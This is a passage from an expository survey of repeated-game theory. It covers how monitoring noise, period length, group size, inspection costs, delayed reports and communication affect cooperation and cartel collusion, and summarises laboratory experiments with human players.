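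Detectability also doesn't distinguish bad news from good news, a difference that is crucial for collective punishment. In the two partnerships with Poisson events, I is 4 a year for accidents (bad news) and about 1.3 a year for clients (good news). At an interest rate of 10%, both are many times larger than r. Yet as the period shrinks, collective punishment can sustain cooperation only in the partnership with accidents.

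### Larger groups

In a large group, the same evidence may have to be used to judge many people's behaviour. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) studied groups in which each player's action and chance together determine an individual outcome, such as whether a task succeeds. Chance affects each player independently, and the public signal depends only on these outcomes.

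Without this noise, very little information is enough to deter defection in a group of any size. Suppose the players learn each period only whether anyone defected. A player who defects alone always changes the report, so the threat of ending cooperation works as well for a thousand players as for two. Now suppose each player defects by accident 1% of the time. In a group of a thousand, the chance that nobody defects by accident in a given period is about 0.004%, so one more defection almost never changes the report.

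Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the available information by channel capacity, C. This is the largest amount by which the signal can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the players' outcomes. They proved that, averaged over N players, the gain from the best deviation is at most a constant times

√[(δ/(1 − δ)) × C/N]

The constant depends on the noise and the range of payoffs. A player's deviation is detectable only to the extent that the signal reveals information about that player's outcome. Because the outcomes are independent, the amounts of information revealed about each player add up to at most C, so the average per player is at most C/N. If C/N is much smaller than 1 − δ, the players behave almost as they would in a one-shot game.

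A market price or a measure of total output carries a limited amount of information however many people contribute to it. To sustain cooperation as the number of people N grows, 1/(1 − δ) must therefore grow at least in proportion to N. Shortening the period raises 1/(1 − δ), but this does not help if C, the information available per period, shrinks at the same rate as 1 − δ. On platforms such as eBay and Airbnb, each seller or host has a separate ratings record, so total information grows with the number of members.

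The theorem limits the average temptation, so it does not rule out cooperation when only a few players are tempted. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller and many buyers, where the seller gains 1 by providing low quality and the buyers have no reason to deviate. If quality matches the seller's intention 90% of the time and everyone observes the quality, the seller can earn 0.875 out of a possible 1, regardless of the number of buyers.

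When everyone is tempted, a group can use less information by auditing its members at random, publicly revealing each player's outcome with some small probability in each period. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that a folk theorem holds with this method if (1 − δ)N log(N)/C approaches zero. This differs from the necessary condition only by the factor log(N), which is about 7 for a thousand members and 14 for a million.

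If the group audits each member a times a year on average, the probability of an audit in one period is aΔ. Capacity per head is roughly proportional to aΔ and the discount rate is about rΔ, so the period length again cancels from their ratio. A group that makes twice as many decisions without more audits gains nothing by this measure. A group that doubles its membership needs about twice as many audits in total to keep the same ratio.

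The factor log(N) comes from how the proof handles individual rewards. Players accumulate rewards over a long block of periods and receive them in the next block. If one player's total becomes too extreme to deliver, everyone's behaviour has to change. Any one player's total is unlikely to become that extreme, but the chance that at least one does increases with the number of players.

### Punishing everyone together

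Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that threatening to abandon cooperation whenever too many outcomes are bad is almost useless in large groups, even if everyone sees every outcome perfectly. The threat can work, and so make individual audits unnecessary, only if 1/(1 − δ) is roughly exponential in the size of the group.

The best collective scheme is a tail test, which punishes everyone if the number of good outcomes falls below a cut-off. Let s be the standard deviation of that number, which grows with √N, and let the cut-off be z standard deviations below the mean. One player's deviation makes the difference between passing and failing with a probability of about φ(z)/s. If failure costs each player L and the gain from deviating is g, deterrence requires

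φ(z)L/s ≥ g

Even honest players fail with probability Φ(−z), and the expected cost of this cannot exceed the range of payoffs, u:

Φ(−z)L ≤ u

Dividing one condition by the other gives φ(z)/Φ(−z) ≥ gs/u. For large z, the left-hand side is close to z, so z must grow in proportion to √N. But φ(z) contains the factor e^(−z²/2), which then shrinks exponentially with N. The punishment L must grow exponentially to compensate, but it cannot exceed u/(1 − δ).

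For example, suppose that payoffs range over 1 unit, deviating gains 0.4, and the outcome is bad 10% of the time for an honest player and 90% of the time for a deviator. An exact binomial calculation shows that 1/(1 − δ) must be at least about 6 in a group of 100, about 100,000 in a group of 1,000 and about 3 billion in a group of 2,000. With daily decisions, the interest rate would have to be below about 0.4% a year for the group of 1,000 and below about 0.00001% for the group of 2,000.

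The same arithmetic explains the impossibility theorem for the duopoly. The variance of the average price there is proportional to 1/Δ, so a shorter period adds noise much as a larger group does. To keep a tail test effective, 1/(1 − δ) would have to grow exponentially with that variance, but as Δ shrinks, 1/(1 − δ) grows only in proportion to the variance.

Large groups that cooperate tend to punish individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each producer's sales, and those who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. The example fits the theory, but the cartel can also rely on legal enforcement, which the players in the model cannot.

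### When observation costs money

In the models discussed so far, players receive evidence about each other's behaviour for free. *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring* (Lehrer and Solan, 2018) studies two players who learn nothing about each other's actions unless they pay for an inspection. An inspection reveals the other player's current action exactly, and both players know that it took place and what it showed. Each inspection costs the same amount regardless of the length of the period. A tax audit, for instance, takes considerable time even if it covers one taxpayer for one year.

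In the prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain only the payoff from mutual defection once the period is short enough. This holds even if the cost of inspection is small compared with the value of the whole relationship, as long as it is large compared with one period's payoff.

To see why, consider the equilibrium that gives one player, Ann, her highest possible payoff, x. If Ann inspects in the first period, she pays c and receives at most one period's payoff before the game continues. With payoffs scaled so that the highest is 1, this requires

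x ≤ (1 − δ) − c + δx

because no continuation can give her more than x. Rearranging gives c ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − x), which fails when Δ is small. So Ann does not inspect in the first period. Her partner, Bob, knows this and defects, and Ann can then earn no more than the payoff from mutual defection in that period. Since the continuation cannot exceed x either, x itself cannot be higher than the mutual-defection payoff.

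Suppose that mutual defection pays 0, the interest rate is 10% a year and an inspection costs 0.001 of the value of receiving the highest payoff forever. The inspection then costs about as much as the highest payoff brings in over three and a half days. If the players choose new actions more often than once in that time, they cannot cooperate at all.

The obstacle is Ann's incentive to inspect, not the total cost of inspections. The gain from one period of cheating is small, so inspecting at random with a probability of order Δ would deter it, and the expected cost per year would stay moderate. But Bob can see only whether Ann inspected, not whether she was supposed to, so he cannot punish her for skipping an inspection. She will therefore inspect only if she receives compensation later, and a run of inspections would eventually entitle her to more than the game can provide. Inspections on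 known dates would avoid this problem, but Bob would then have a reason to cooperate only on those dates.

The result depends on how the cost of observation changes with speed. Lehrer and Solan note that the folk theorem holds when an inspection costs about as much as one period's payoff, so that the inspection cost falls as periods get shorter. *Repeated games with observation costs* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion for players who can secretly observe past actions. If each observation's cost is small enough, they can sustain nearly any outcome of the usual folk theorem in a wide class of games, including a variant of the prisoner's dilemma.

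## Delayed reports, slower decisions and communication as remedies

Players who act frequently may have plenty of evidence about a year's conduct but very little about any one action. To remedy this, they can keep each action fixed for longer, arrange to see the evidence later and in larger batches, or collect better evidence about individuals. Slower actions help only if nobody can secretly speed up, later reports help only if nobody can look early, and evidence about individuals helps only if people report it truthfully.

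### One threat for many periods

Pearce and colleagues showed in 1991 how frequent action can destroy cooperation, and they analysed delayed reports in the same paper. In their scheme, the partners still choose in every period whether to work or shirk, but they receive the signals from all T periods together at the end of the block. Each signal shows success or failure, and a failure has probability F if both partners work and lF if one shirks. The partners work throughout the block. If all T signals show failure, they end cooperation with probability α. Otherwise they continue.

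If both work, the probability of T failures is F^T. Shirking in any one period multiplies it by l. The temptation is greatest in the first period, when the punishment is furthest away, so the scheme deters shirking if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ^T α(l − 1)F^T v

The value of the relationship satisfies

v = (1 − δ^T)π + δ^T(1 − αF^T)v

Setting α as low as deterrence allows and combining the two gives

v = π − [(1 − δ)/(1 − δ^T)] × g/(l − 1)

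With T = 1 this is the earlier formula, in which the loss from false positives is g/(l − 1). As δ approaches 1, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1/T, so a block of T periods cuts the loss to 1/T of its size at T = 1. In this limit, with π = 1, g = 0.5 and l = 2, the partners lose 0.5 to false positives if they see each signal immediately and 0.125 if they see four at a time.

The partners lose less because one threat covers the whole block. If F is 0.1 and T is 4, honest partners see four failures in one block out of 10,000, and shirking in any single period doubles that risk. Partners who see each signal as it arrives need a new threat in every period, and they lose from the false positives in all of them. Shirking twice in a block isn't worthwhile either, because the second lapse doubles the risk again and so adds more risk than the first.

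Longer blocks require more patience, because α cannot exceed 1 and four failures in a row are rare even when someone shirks. In this example, partners who choose their effort daily can use three-day blocks at an interest rate of 10% a year. Four-day blocks require a rate below about 6.4%, and five-day blocks a rate below about 0.66%. The partners could also punish after blocks with only one success, but honest partners produce those much more often than blocks with none.

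### Yearly reports and yearly decisions

Delayed reports can make cooperation possible in the business that prepares proposals for clients. Clients accept an average of three proposals a year if both partners work and one if a partner shirks. When the partners chose their effort daily and saw each acceptance as it happened, they could not cooperate at all. If they still choose daily but learn only at the end of the year how many clients accepted, they can sustain cooperation at an interest rate of 10% by ending it with probability 0.75 after a year with no acceptances. Each partner then gets a payoff of 0.74.

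Partners who fix their effort for the whole year earn 0.92, although they use the same evidence. They need to deter only a full year of shirking, which makes an empty year 7.4 times as likely. Partners who choose daily must also deter shirking for a single day, which makes an empty year only about 0.5% more likely. The threat of punishment after an empty year is more than three times as strong, relative to the shirker's gain, against a year of shirking as against a day of it. Delayed information is therefore only a partial substitute for slower decisions.

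The next table shows the highest payoff these partners can get from a rule that punishes reports with too few clients.

| Time between reports | Payoff with daily choices |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 |
| 6 months | 0.49 |
| 1 year | 0.74 |
| 2 years | 0.81 |
| 4 years | 0.84 |
| 7 years | 0.83 |
| 10 years | 0 |

Delay hurts cooperation once reports are so far apart that discounting weakens the threat of punishment more than the extra evidence strengthens it. With perfect monitoring, extra evidence has no value, so delay can only hurt.

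### Who holds the record

The delayed scheme fails if the partners see the signals as they arrive. Rahman points out that a player who knows of even one good signal no longer fears punishment for that block. If F is 0.1, honest partners would see a good signal in the first period nine times out of ten. Each partner also has a reason to check the record secretly, because one who did could shirk from the first good signal until the next report while the other kept working.

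The partners therefore need someone else to hold the evidence, and it must be evidence they don't come across in their own work. An accountant can hold customer complaints until December, for example, but can't delay news of a client's acceptance, because the partner who takes the client's call hears it directly.

Reports don't have to arrive in batches. Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, studied a firm that chooses the quality of its product and sells to a succession of customers. Nobody, including the firm, can observe the quality of a unit until some time after its sale. They found that the best payoff for a sufficiently patient firm is

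v = π − [1/(1 + E)] × g/(l − 1)

where E is the expected discounted number of periods before the first news arrives. If each report comes exactly one period late, E is δ, and the cost of false positives falls by almost half, as it does with batches of two.

Irregular delays help less than fixed ones. Suppose each report arrives either at once or two periods late, with equal probability. The average lag is still one period, but the first news arrives after only 0.75 periods on average. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, a very patient firm loses 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a fixed lag of one period and 0.5 for no lag. Obara and Bhaskar also report that Kobayashi and Ohta showed the batch scheme of Pearce and colleagues to be the best possible for any block length if players are patient enough.

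### Withholding a continuous signal

Rahman concludes that punishing only an unbroken run of failures is too lenient to deter cheating when noise is Brownian and periods are very short, however long the delay. Over a short period, the price is about as likely to fall as to rise, whatever the firms do. The probability that it falls on all 30 days of a month is roughly one in a billion, and cheating on one of those days hardly changes it. Dividing the month into more periods shrinks this probability exponentially, much faster than it shrinks the gain from cheating for one period.

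A cut-off for the average price over the whole block would work better. Suppose the firms see only this average, after a time c. Cheating for one period of length Δ shifts it by dΔ/(σ√c) standard deviations. The deterrent is then proportional to Δ, like the temptation, so the period length cancels. If the firms are patient, the cost of false positives becomes roughly

gσ/(dz√c)

This is the cost from the duopoly model with Δ replaced by the reporting interval c. For the same cut-off z, firms that set output daily but see prices monthly would lose between a sixth and a fifth as much as firms that see prices daily.

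But a firm that sells at the market price learns the price from its own sales, so no accountant can withhold it. Firms in such a market must either find other evidence or keep something else secret.

### What the lysine producers changed

The lysine producers found evidence other than the price. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, when the producers failed to reach their target price, European executives at a dinner in Chicago blamed the American producer Archer Daniels Midland, whose representative replied that one could point a lot of fingers. The company was in fact overproducing, but the executives could not prove it from the price.

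The producers then agreed on sales quotas. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how the scheme worked. For 1992, the five companies divided a world total of 185,000 tons, of which Archer Daniels Midland received 48,000 and the Japanese company Ajinomoto 73,500. Each company reported its sales by telephone or mail to an Ajinomoto executive, who prepared monthly scorecards and distributed them at quarterly meetings. These figures determined how much lysine a company that exceeded its quota had to buy from the others.

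The cartel's evidence now identified individual companies, and it arrived as monthly totals instead of a continuous flow. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that these changes removed two of the conditions for their impossibility theorem. The individual figures probably mattered more, because they allowed the cartel to use transfers. Averaging the market price over a longer period would have reduced the noise but would not have shown which companies were overproducing.

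Transfers also make early access to the evidence less damaging. The International Steel Agreement of 1926, another of Harrington and Skrzypacz's examples, charged a country four dollars for each ton above its quota and paid it two dollars for each ton below. An extra ton therefore cost a country two dollars if it was below its quota and four if it was above, whatever the others had sold. No country could learn from early figures that extra sales would cost it nothing for the rest of the quarter, whereas partners can learn that they are safe from punishment when an early success rules it out for the whole block.

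The cartel had trouble getting honest sales figures. A company that reported high sales had to compensate its rivals, so it had a reason to underreport. The Korean producer Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Nevertheless, the agreement was largely successful.

Harrington and Skrzypacz explain why firms might report truthfully. If everyone knows total demand, they can see when a false report makes the reported total wrong. They cannot tell who lied, but they can all stop colluding, and this threat keeps patient firms honest. When demand fluctuates, a low total may come from a lie or from a weak month. Harrington and Skrzypacz proved that firms can still report truthfully and collude if demand is not too volatile. Transfers between firms then deter overselling.

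The makers of citric acid had outside auditors from Switzerland check their reported sales, but their reporting procedure gave Hoffmann-La Roche an advantage. The other four companies sent their figures to a Hoffmann-La Roche executive, who added the company's own sales before telling everyone the results. Hoffmann-La Roche therefore knew what its rivals had reported when it made its own report.

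### Secret monitoring

Rahman's *The Power of Communication* keeps the market of the duopoly theorem, with flexible production, a Brownian price and no side payments, and shows two ways for firms to collude in it. In both, a mediator privately recommends actions to each firm, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's blind game, but here the firms can see the price at all times. Each firm is free to ignore its recommendation and doesn't know the other's.

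The simpler method, secret monitoring, is easiest to follow in a prisoner's dilemma. Rahman's version has the same payoffs as Sugaya and Wolitzky's: each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Both players watch a Brownian signal that tends to be higher when one player cooperates than when neither does. If the other player cooperates too, this either raises the signal further or leaves it unchanged.

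In every period, there is a high probability, say 95%, that the mediator asks a given player to cooperate. Otherwise, the mediator asks that player to defect. The draws for the two players are independent. After the signal has moved, the mediator reveals both recommendations. If they were the same, future payoffs don't change. If the mediator asked Ann to cooperate and Bob to defect, a rise in the signal shifts some future payoff from Bob to Ann, and a fall shifts the same amount from Ann to Bob.

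Ann then wants the signal to rise, so she has a reason to cooperate. Bob wants it to fall, so he has a reason to defect as the mediator asked. A transfer can motivate both of them, which it could not do for the two partners who shared revenue, because Ann would lower the signal by disobeying and Bob would raise it.

Ann must not know whether Bob is cooperating or testing her. If she knew he was cooperating, she would know that no transfer would follow, and she would defect. Since she doesn't know, an occasional test deters her in every period. The players' average payoff is 0.95, and patient players can bring it closer to 1 by testing less often. The transfer needed in each period is proportional to r√Δ divided by the probability of a test, so patient players need only small transfers however fast they act.

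The mediator has to keep each recommendation secret only until the period ends. But the signal must make it possible to tell an obedient player from a disobedient one, which depends on how the players' actions affect it. For example, if the signal is lower when one player cooperates than when no one does, the players can disobey without revealing which of them did. The duopoly requires a similar condition. When it fails, firms must again punish everyone after low prices, and the recommendations must stay secret for longer.

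### Infrequent coordination

In Rahman's second method, the mediator keeps its recommendations secret for a whole block of time, perhaps a week. It usually asks each firm to supply half the monopoly quantity but occasionally asks for more or less. It also keeps a hidden score for each firm. When the price falls, each firm's score moves up or down at random. When the price rises, a firm's score tends to go up if its rival received an unusual recommendation and down if the rival received the usual one.

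The mediator sets the probabilities so that an obedient firm's score does not tend to rise or fall, even given everything the firm knows. A large enough departure from the recommended output, in either direction, tends to raise the score. At the end of the block, the mediator publishes the recommendations and the scores, and a firm whose score exceeds a cut-off loses some of its future profit.

The pooled test described earlier failed because firms could tell from early prices how likely a price war was. The hidden score prevents this. A firm sees every price, but it cannot tell how prices have affected its own score without knowing what its rival was asked to supply. It therefore never becomes confident that it has escaped punishment, so the same threat can deter cheating throughout the block. Firms lose less profit to false positives as blocks become longer.

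The mediator can detect cheating because extra output affects the price differently at different levels of total supply. Suppose the expected price is 1/√Q. Adding 0.1 units to a total of 0.8 lowers the price by 0.064, but adding 0.1 to a total of 1.2 lowers it by only 0.036. The effect of cheating therefore depends on the rival's instruction, which the mediator knows and the cheating firm does not. If demand is linear, an extra unit has the same effect whatever the rival supplies, and the method fails. Sannikov and Skrzypacz used linear demand in their numerical example, so infrequent coordination would not make collusion possible there.

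Rahman also assumes that deviations have a minimum size, because his scheme cannot deter extremely small ones. He notes that this assumption is unnecessary if firms produce in discrete amounts or pay a fixed cost to change output. His result also requires that firms be sufficiently patient and that half the monopoly profit exceed the most a firm could earn against a rival that supplies the whole monopoly quantity.

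Rahman's prisoner's dilemma illustrates more clearly how much patience this takes. Suppose the signal rises by an average of 1 a day if both players cooperate, falls by 1 if only one does and has no trend if neither does. Its random movement has a standard deviation of 1 a day. The mediator asks each player to defect a tenth of the time and uses blocks of 100 days. With Rahman's cut-off, honest players trigger a punishment in about one block in 740 and earn about 0.70. But even though the signal is very informative within days, the interest rate must be below about 1.7% a year, or the required punishment would exceed everything a player has to lose. Rahman chose the cut-off to make the proof transparent and leaves the best one as an open question, so a better scheme might need less patience.

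Rahman suggests that trade associations could help firms communicate in these ways. He cites a review of 22 European cartel decisions from 2000 to 2005, in which at least half involved trade associations or other outside facilitators. These cases support the idea that cartels need someone to manage their information, but they are weaker evidence for secret monitoring. The lysine and citric acid producers used their intermediaries to collect sales figures, and no secret instructions to overproduce appear in the accounts of those cartels.

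If firms did use such instructions, evidence that they took business from each other without retaliation would not show that a cartel had failed, because some apparent cheating is part of the agreement in Rahman's schemes. Defence lawyers use such evidence to argue that a cartel had failed.

The mediator needs no power to punish, but the firms must trust it to keep each firm's instructions secret from the other. A firm that knew the other's instructions would know when it could cheat safely. Rahman shows that firms can sometimes do without a mediator by choosing their own unusual outputs at random and announcing them after the block. Each firm must then be indifferent between the possible announcements, or it would choose the most profitable one instead of randomising.

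### Talk that turns private sales into evidence

Firms may also have information that is of little use until they compare it. In *On Communication and Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2016) studied Stigler's problem of secret price cuts, in which sellers see their own sales but not their rivals' prices or sales.

In their model, sellers who charge similar prices have closely correlated sales, and the correlation weakens if one of them cuts its price. The sellers therefore tell each other whether their sales were high or low. They continue to collude if the reports agree and may start a price war if the reports differ. They don't punish a seller for low sales alone, so a seller gains nothing by hiding them.

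Suppose sales follow a bell curve and each of two sellers reports whether its sales were above or below their usual median. If the two sellers' sales have a correlation of 0.95, honest reports disagree about 10% of the time. If a price cut reduced the correlation to 0.5 and changed nothing else, honest reports would disagree 33% of the time. The seller that cut its price would like to match the other's report but doesn't know what the other will say.

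Awaya and Krishna identified conditions under which sellers with the same discount factor can come close to full collusion if they talk, but not if they don't. The sellers' reports improve monitoring even though they are unverified and cost nothing to make. The sellers don't need to keep information from each other for long, but they must report at the same time, because a seller in Hoffmann-La Roche's position, which hears the other reports first, could repeat them.

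### Living with late information

Players sometimes receive information late, and at different times, without choosing to. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) asked whether these delays prevent cooperation. In one of their examples, two friends exchange gifts by post. Neither knows when the other's parcel will arrive, but each can read the postmark.

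If every signal arrives within K periods, players can divide the game into K + 1 separate threads. With a maximum lag of nine periods, there are ten threads: periods 1, 11, 21 and so on form the first, periods 2, 12, 22 and so on the second, and the rest follow the same pattern. Players respond to a signal only in later periods of the same thread, when everyone has received it.

Each thread is like a game without lags but with a discount factor of δ^(K+1). If cooperation without lags requires a discount factor of at least 1/2, then with ten threads δ^10 must be at least 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.933. Patient players can therefore sustain the same payoffs as if their information had arrived at once. Nobody has to hold information back, because a player who sees a signal early gains nothing from it. The others will not react until play returns to that thread, and what happens in one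 thread does not affect the rest.

Fudenberg and colleagues extended the result to lags with no upper limit and to signals that may never arrive. The players may then disagree about what has happened, so the proofs need further assumptions. One proof covers two players whose signals are almost perfect when they arrive, and the other covers larger groups that observe noisy signals and can exchange messages every period.

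The threads make late information harmless but no more precise. Each response still relies on one period's evidence, whereas the partners who received four signals at once could judge them together. If periods are so short that one period's evidence is too weak to sustain cooperation, waiting longer to respond to it only adds discounting.

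## Experiments with human players

Economists have tested both parts of the theory by paying people to play repeated games in laboratories, where the experimenter sets the period length and the amount of noise. Faster play greatly increases cooperation when participants see each other's actions. When they see only a noisy price, faster play has a small effect, and only if they can talk before they play.

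### Faster play without noise

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) reports an experiment on whether rapid adjustment encourages cooperation. The motivating example was a computer system that let US airlines change their fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares in the early 1990s. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped the airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

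Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma that lasted 60 seconds. In the continuous version, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and the screen showed each switch within a twentieth of a second. In a slower version, the minute consisted of eight steps, and players learned each other's choices only at the end of each step. In the slowest version, each player made a single choice for the whole minute. The possible earnings were the same in all three, so only Δ differed. Each student played 32 games and changed partners at random after every game.

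A player earned 10 points if both players cooperated throughout and 0 for cooperating while the other defected. The payoffs for defecting while the other cooperated and for both defecting varied from game to game. The table shows the median share of time both players cooperated, after they had played twelve games.

| Payoff from defecting alone | Payoff if both defect | Continuous | Eight steps | One choice |
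|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0 |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0 |
| 14 | 8 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0 | 0 |

Friedman and Oprea then ran sessions with between 2 and 60 steps a minute, using the payoffs in the second row. Cooperation never became established at two or four steps a minute. It rose steadily as the number of steps increased, and at 60 steps a minute it came close to the level reached in continuous time.

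These games had a known end, so by the usual backward reasoning nobody should have cooperated at any speed. Friedman and Oprea's explanation is that people accept small losses. Let x be the payoff from defecting alone, y the payoff if both defect, and τ the time a player needs to react, as a fraction of the game. The best reply to a partner who will defect at a certain moment is to defect just before, which earns x instead of 10 for a time τ. A player who plans to cooperate to the end misses this gain and also earns 0 instead of y while reacting to the partner's defection. The total loss is

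(x + y − 10)τ

In the continuous games, the median reaction took 0.6 seconds, about 1% of the game. With x = 18 and y = 4, a player who plans to cooperate to the end therefore loses at most 0.12 points out of 10. In a game with eight steps, that player can lose 1.5 points.

Under some further assumptions about when players stop cooperating, the predicted median rate of cooperation is

1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y)

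For the payoffs in the second row, the formula gives 96% in continuous time and 47% with eight steps, compared with 89% and 50% in the experiment. It gives zero for four steps or fewer. Friedman and Oprea chose their assumptions partly to fit behaviour they had already seen, and they acknowledge that other assumptions would give other predictions. But they ran the sessions with 2 to 60 steps afterwards, and the formula described those well too.

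Speed also helped pairs to start cooperating, a problem the folk theorem leaves open. The computer chose the first actions at random, so three quarters of pairs began with at least one player defecting. Of these, 95% reached mutual cooperation at some point, typically within three seconds. A player who tries cooperating loses very little if the partner doesn't follow, because they can switch back almost at once. For the same reason, early defections seldom did lasting damage, and in 82% of cases the defector soon went back to cooperating.

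### Known and random endings

*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) reports similar behaviour among students in Bologna. The students could switch actions about six times a second. In 60-second games with a known end, the median cooperation rate was 91% from the thirteenth game on.

Participants also played games that could end at any moment. A constant risk of ending has the same effect as an interest rate, so these games are closer to the theory than games with a known end. Each player earned 1 point a second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points a second and the cooperator lost 2. When a game lasts 20 seconds on average, the condition for cooperation under perfect monitoring, rΔ ≤ ln(1 + π/g), holds as long as players react within about 14 seconds. Participants who switched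 to defection against a defecting partner took about 1.5 seconds on average to do so.

| Length of game | Mean cooperation | Median cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, known end | 66% | 84% |
| 60 seconds on average, random end | 67% | 85% |
| 20 seconds, known end | 63% | 79% |
| 20 seconds on average, random end | 52% | 47% |

Participants cooperated much less in short games with a random end than in those with a known end, even though cooperation was easily an equilibrium in the random-end games. Dal Bó had found the opposite in games with separate rounds.

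Bigoni, Casari and colleagues attribute the difference to learning. Someone who always defects against a partner willing to cooperate earns 2 points a second until the partner reacts and nothing afterwards. Averaged over games, this comes to 0.06 points a second in the long games with a known end, but 0.48 in the short games with a random end, because some of those end almost immediately. Mutual cooperation still earns twice as much, but participants whose games happened to be short had less chance to learn this and gave up defecting more slowly. In an extra treatment, the games had the same varying lengths, but participants knew each length in advance. Comparing the treatments, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues concluded that the unpredictable endings had slowed learning more than the varying lengths had.

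In the games with a known end, players learned to cooperate for longer as they gained experience, whereas in experiments with separate rounds people typically learn to defect earlier. In the 60-second games, cooperation broke down 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7 seconds before the end in the last five.

Both experiments used pairs. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues report that Charness and colleagues found a somewhat smaller benefit from continuous time when four people contributed to a common project.

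### How people respond to noisy evidence

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied how people treat evidence that may be misleading, which the theory of noisy monitoring depends on. The 384 participants, at Harvard, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the computer reversed each player's choice with a fixed probability, usually 1/8. Players saw their partner's resulting action but not the intended one. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8.

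Participants who cooperated lost 2 points and gave their partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. When the benefit was 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and participants cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time.

A low error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation. With a benefit of 8, participants cooperated 78% of the time when there were no errors, 82% when the error rate was 1/16 and 59% when it was 1/8.

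Participants adapted to the noise by becoming more lenient. In noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated again after a partner's first defection between 63% and 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 65% of participants in noisy games based their choices on more than the last round, compared with 28% in games without errors. Many punished only after two defections in a row. Some returned to cooperation after punishing, and several said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

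In effect, these people waited for more evidence, which the firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model cannot do because a rival would exploit the delay. Lenient players can be exploited here too. If there were no errors, a player facing someone who punishes only two defections in a row could defect every second round without being punished. With a benefit of 8, this would earn an average of 7 points a round instead of the 6 from cooperating. Some participants reported trying to exploit lenient partners. Even so, the strategies that did well in the treatments with cooperative equilibria were lenient.

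The participants also had better evidence than the firms. Each saw a separate signal of the partner's action, and every action had the same chance of error, however quickly they played. As Fudenberg and colleagues describe it, Aoyagi and Fréchette's earlier experiment was closer to a market. Its participants saw one noisy number, with the same distribution whichever of the two players had defected. They cooperated less as the noise increased, and when there was noise they reacted only to the latest signal.

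The Harvard result has been replicated successfully. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of them. The effects were on average about two thirds of their original size. FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the Harvard experiment among the successes. Dreber worked on both the original experiment and the replication project.

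### Testing the rise and fall of collusion

Unlike these experiments, one by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo combined noise with changes in speed. It used the duopoly described earlier, in which collusion is an equilibrium only if firms set their output every second round. Participants at Tilburg University chose between a low and a high output. Each played seven games, always with a new partner, and the games ended randomly at a rate that matched the duopoly's interest rate.

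Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, reported on the first 96 participants. Overall, they chose the low output about a quarter of the time, with no significant difference between the three speeds. In the early games, those who decided every round cooperated most, as the simple argument for speed suggests. Cooperation then declined among them and among those who decided every third round, but not among those who decided every second round. In the last four games, participants who decided every second round cooperated significantly more than those who decided every third round, but not significantly more than those who decided every round.

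As participants gained experience, choosing the low output at the start of a game became more profitable for those who decided every second round, but not for the others. Bigoni and colleagues concluded that people need time to discover the harm that speed can do, because the harm is less obvious than the benefit.

This support for the theory disappeared when Bigoni and colleagues added 48 participants. Cooperation fell to a low level at all three speeds, with no significant differences between them, so the results no longer showed the predicted rise and fall.

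### What changed when participants could talk

The theory predicts only that collusion is possible when firms decide every second round, and the participants may have failed to coordinate on it. Bigoni and colleagues therefore recruited another 144 people and let each pair chat for two minutes before a game, but not during it. The table compares the full samples.

| Rounds between decisions | Low output, no chat | Low output, with chat | Low output in first round, no chat | Low output in first round, with chat |
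|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 70% | 34% | 89% |
| 2 | 24% | 74% | 25% | 86% |
| 3 | 23% | 66% | 26% | 79% |

Talking had a far larger effect than speed. It roughly tripled cooperation, even at the two speeds where collusion was not an equilibrium. The differences between speeds in the table are not significant, but joint cooperation lasted longest when participants decided every second round. On average, it took 5.9 rounds for anyone to choose the high output, compared with 2.9 when participants decided every round and 3.1 when they decided every third round.

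Part of that difference was due to chance. Games with decisions every second round lasted about 17 rounds, while the others lasted about 10 and 12, so cooperation had more time to continue. When Bigoni and colleagues adjusted for game length, the advantage in how long cooperation lasted was no longer significant compared with deciding every round, and only weakly significant compared with deciding every third round. The same adjustment strengthened the result for overall cooperation, because participants tended to cooperate less in longer games. After the adjustment, the estimated cooperation rate with decisions every second round was 11 percentage points higher than with decisions every round and 13 points higher than with decisions every third round, and both differences were significant.

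The predicted rise and fall appears after communication, but it is modest and depends on the measure. Participants met only others in their own group of eight, so there were just six independent groups for each speed.

### Whether cooperation failed for the predicted reason

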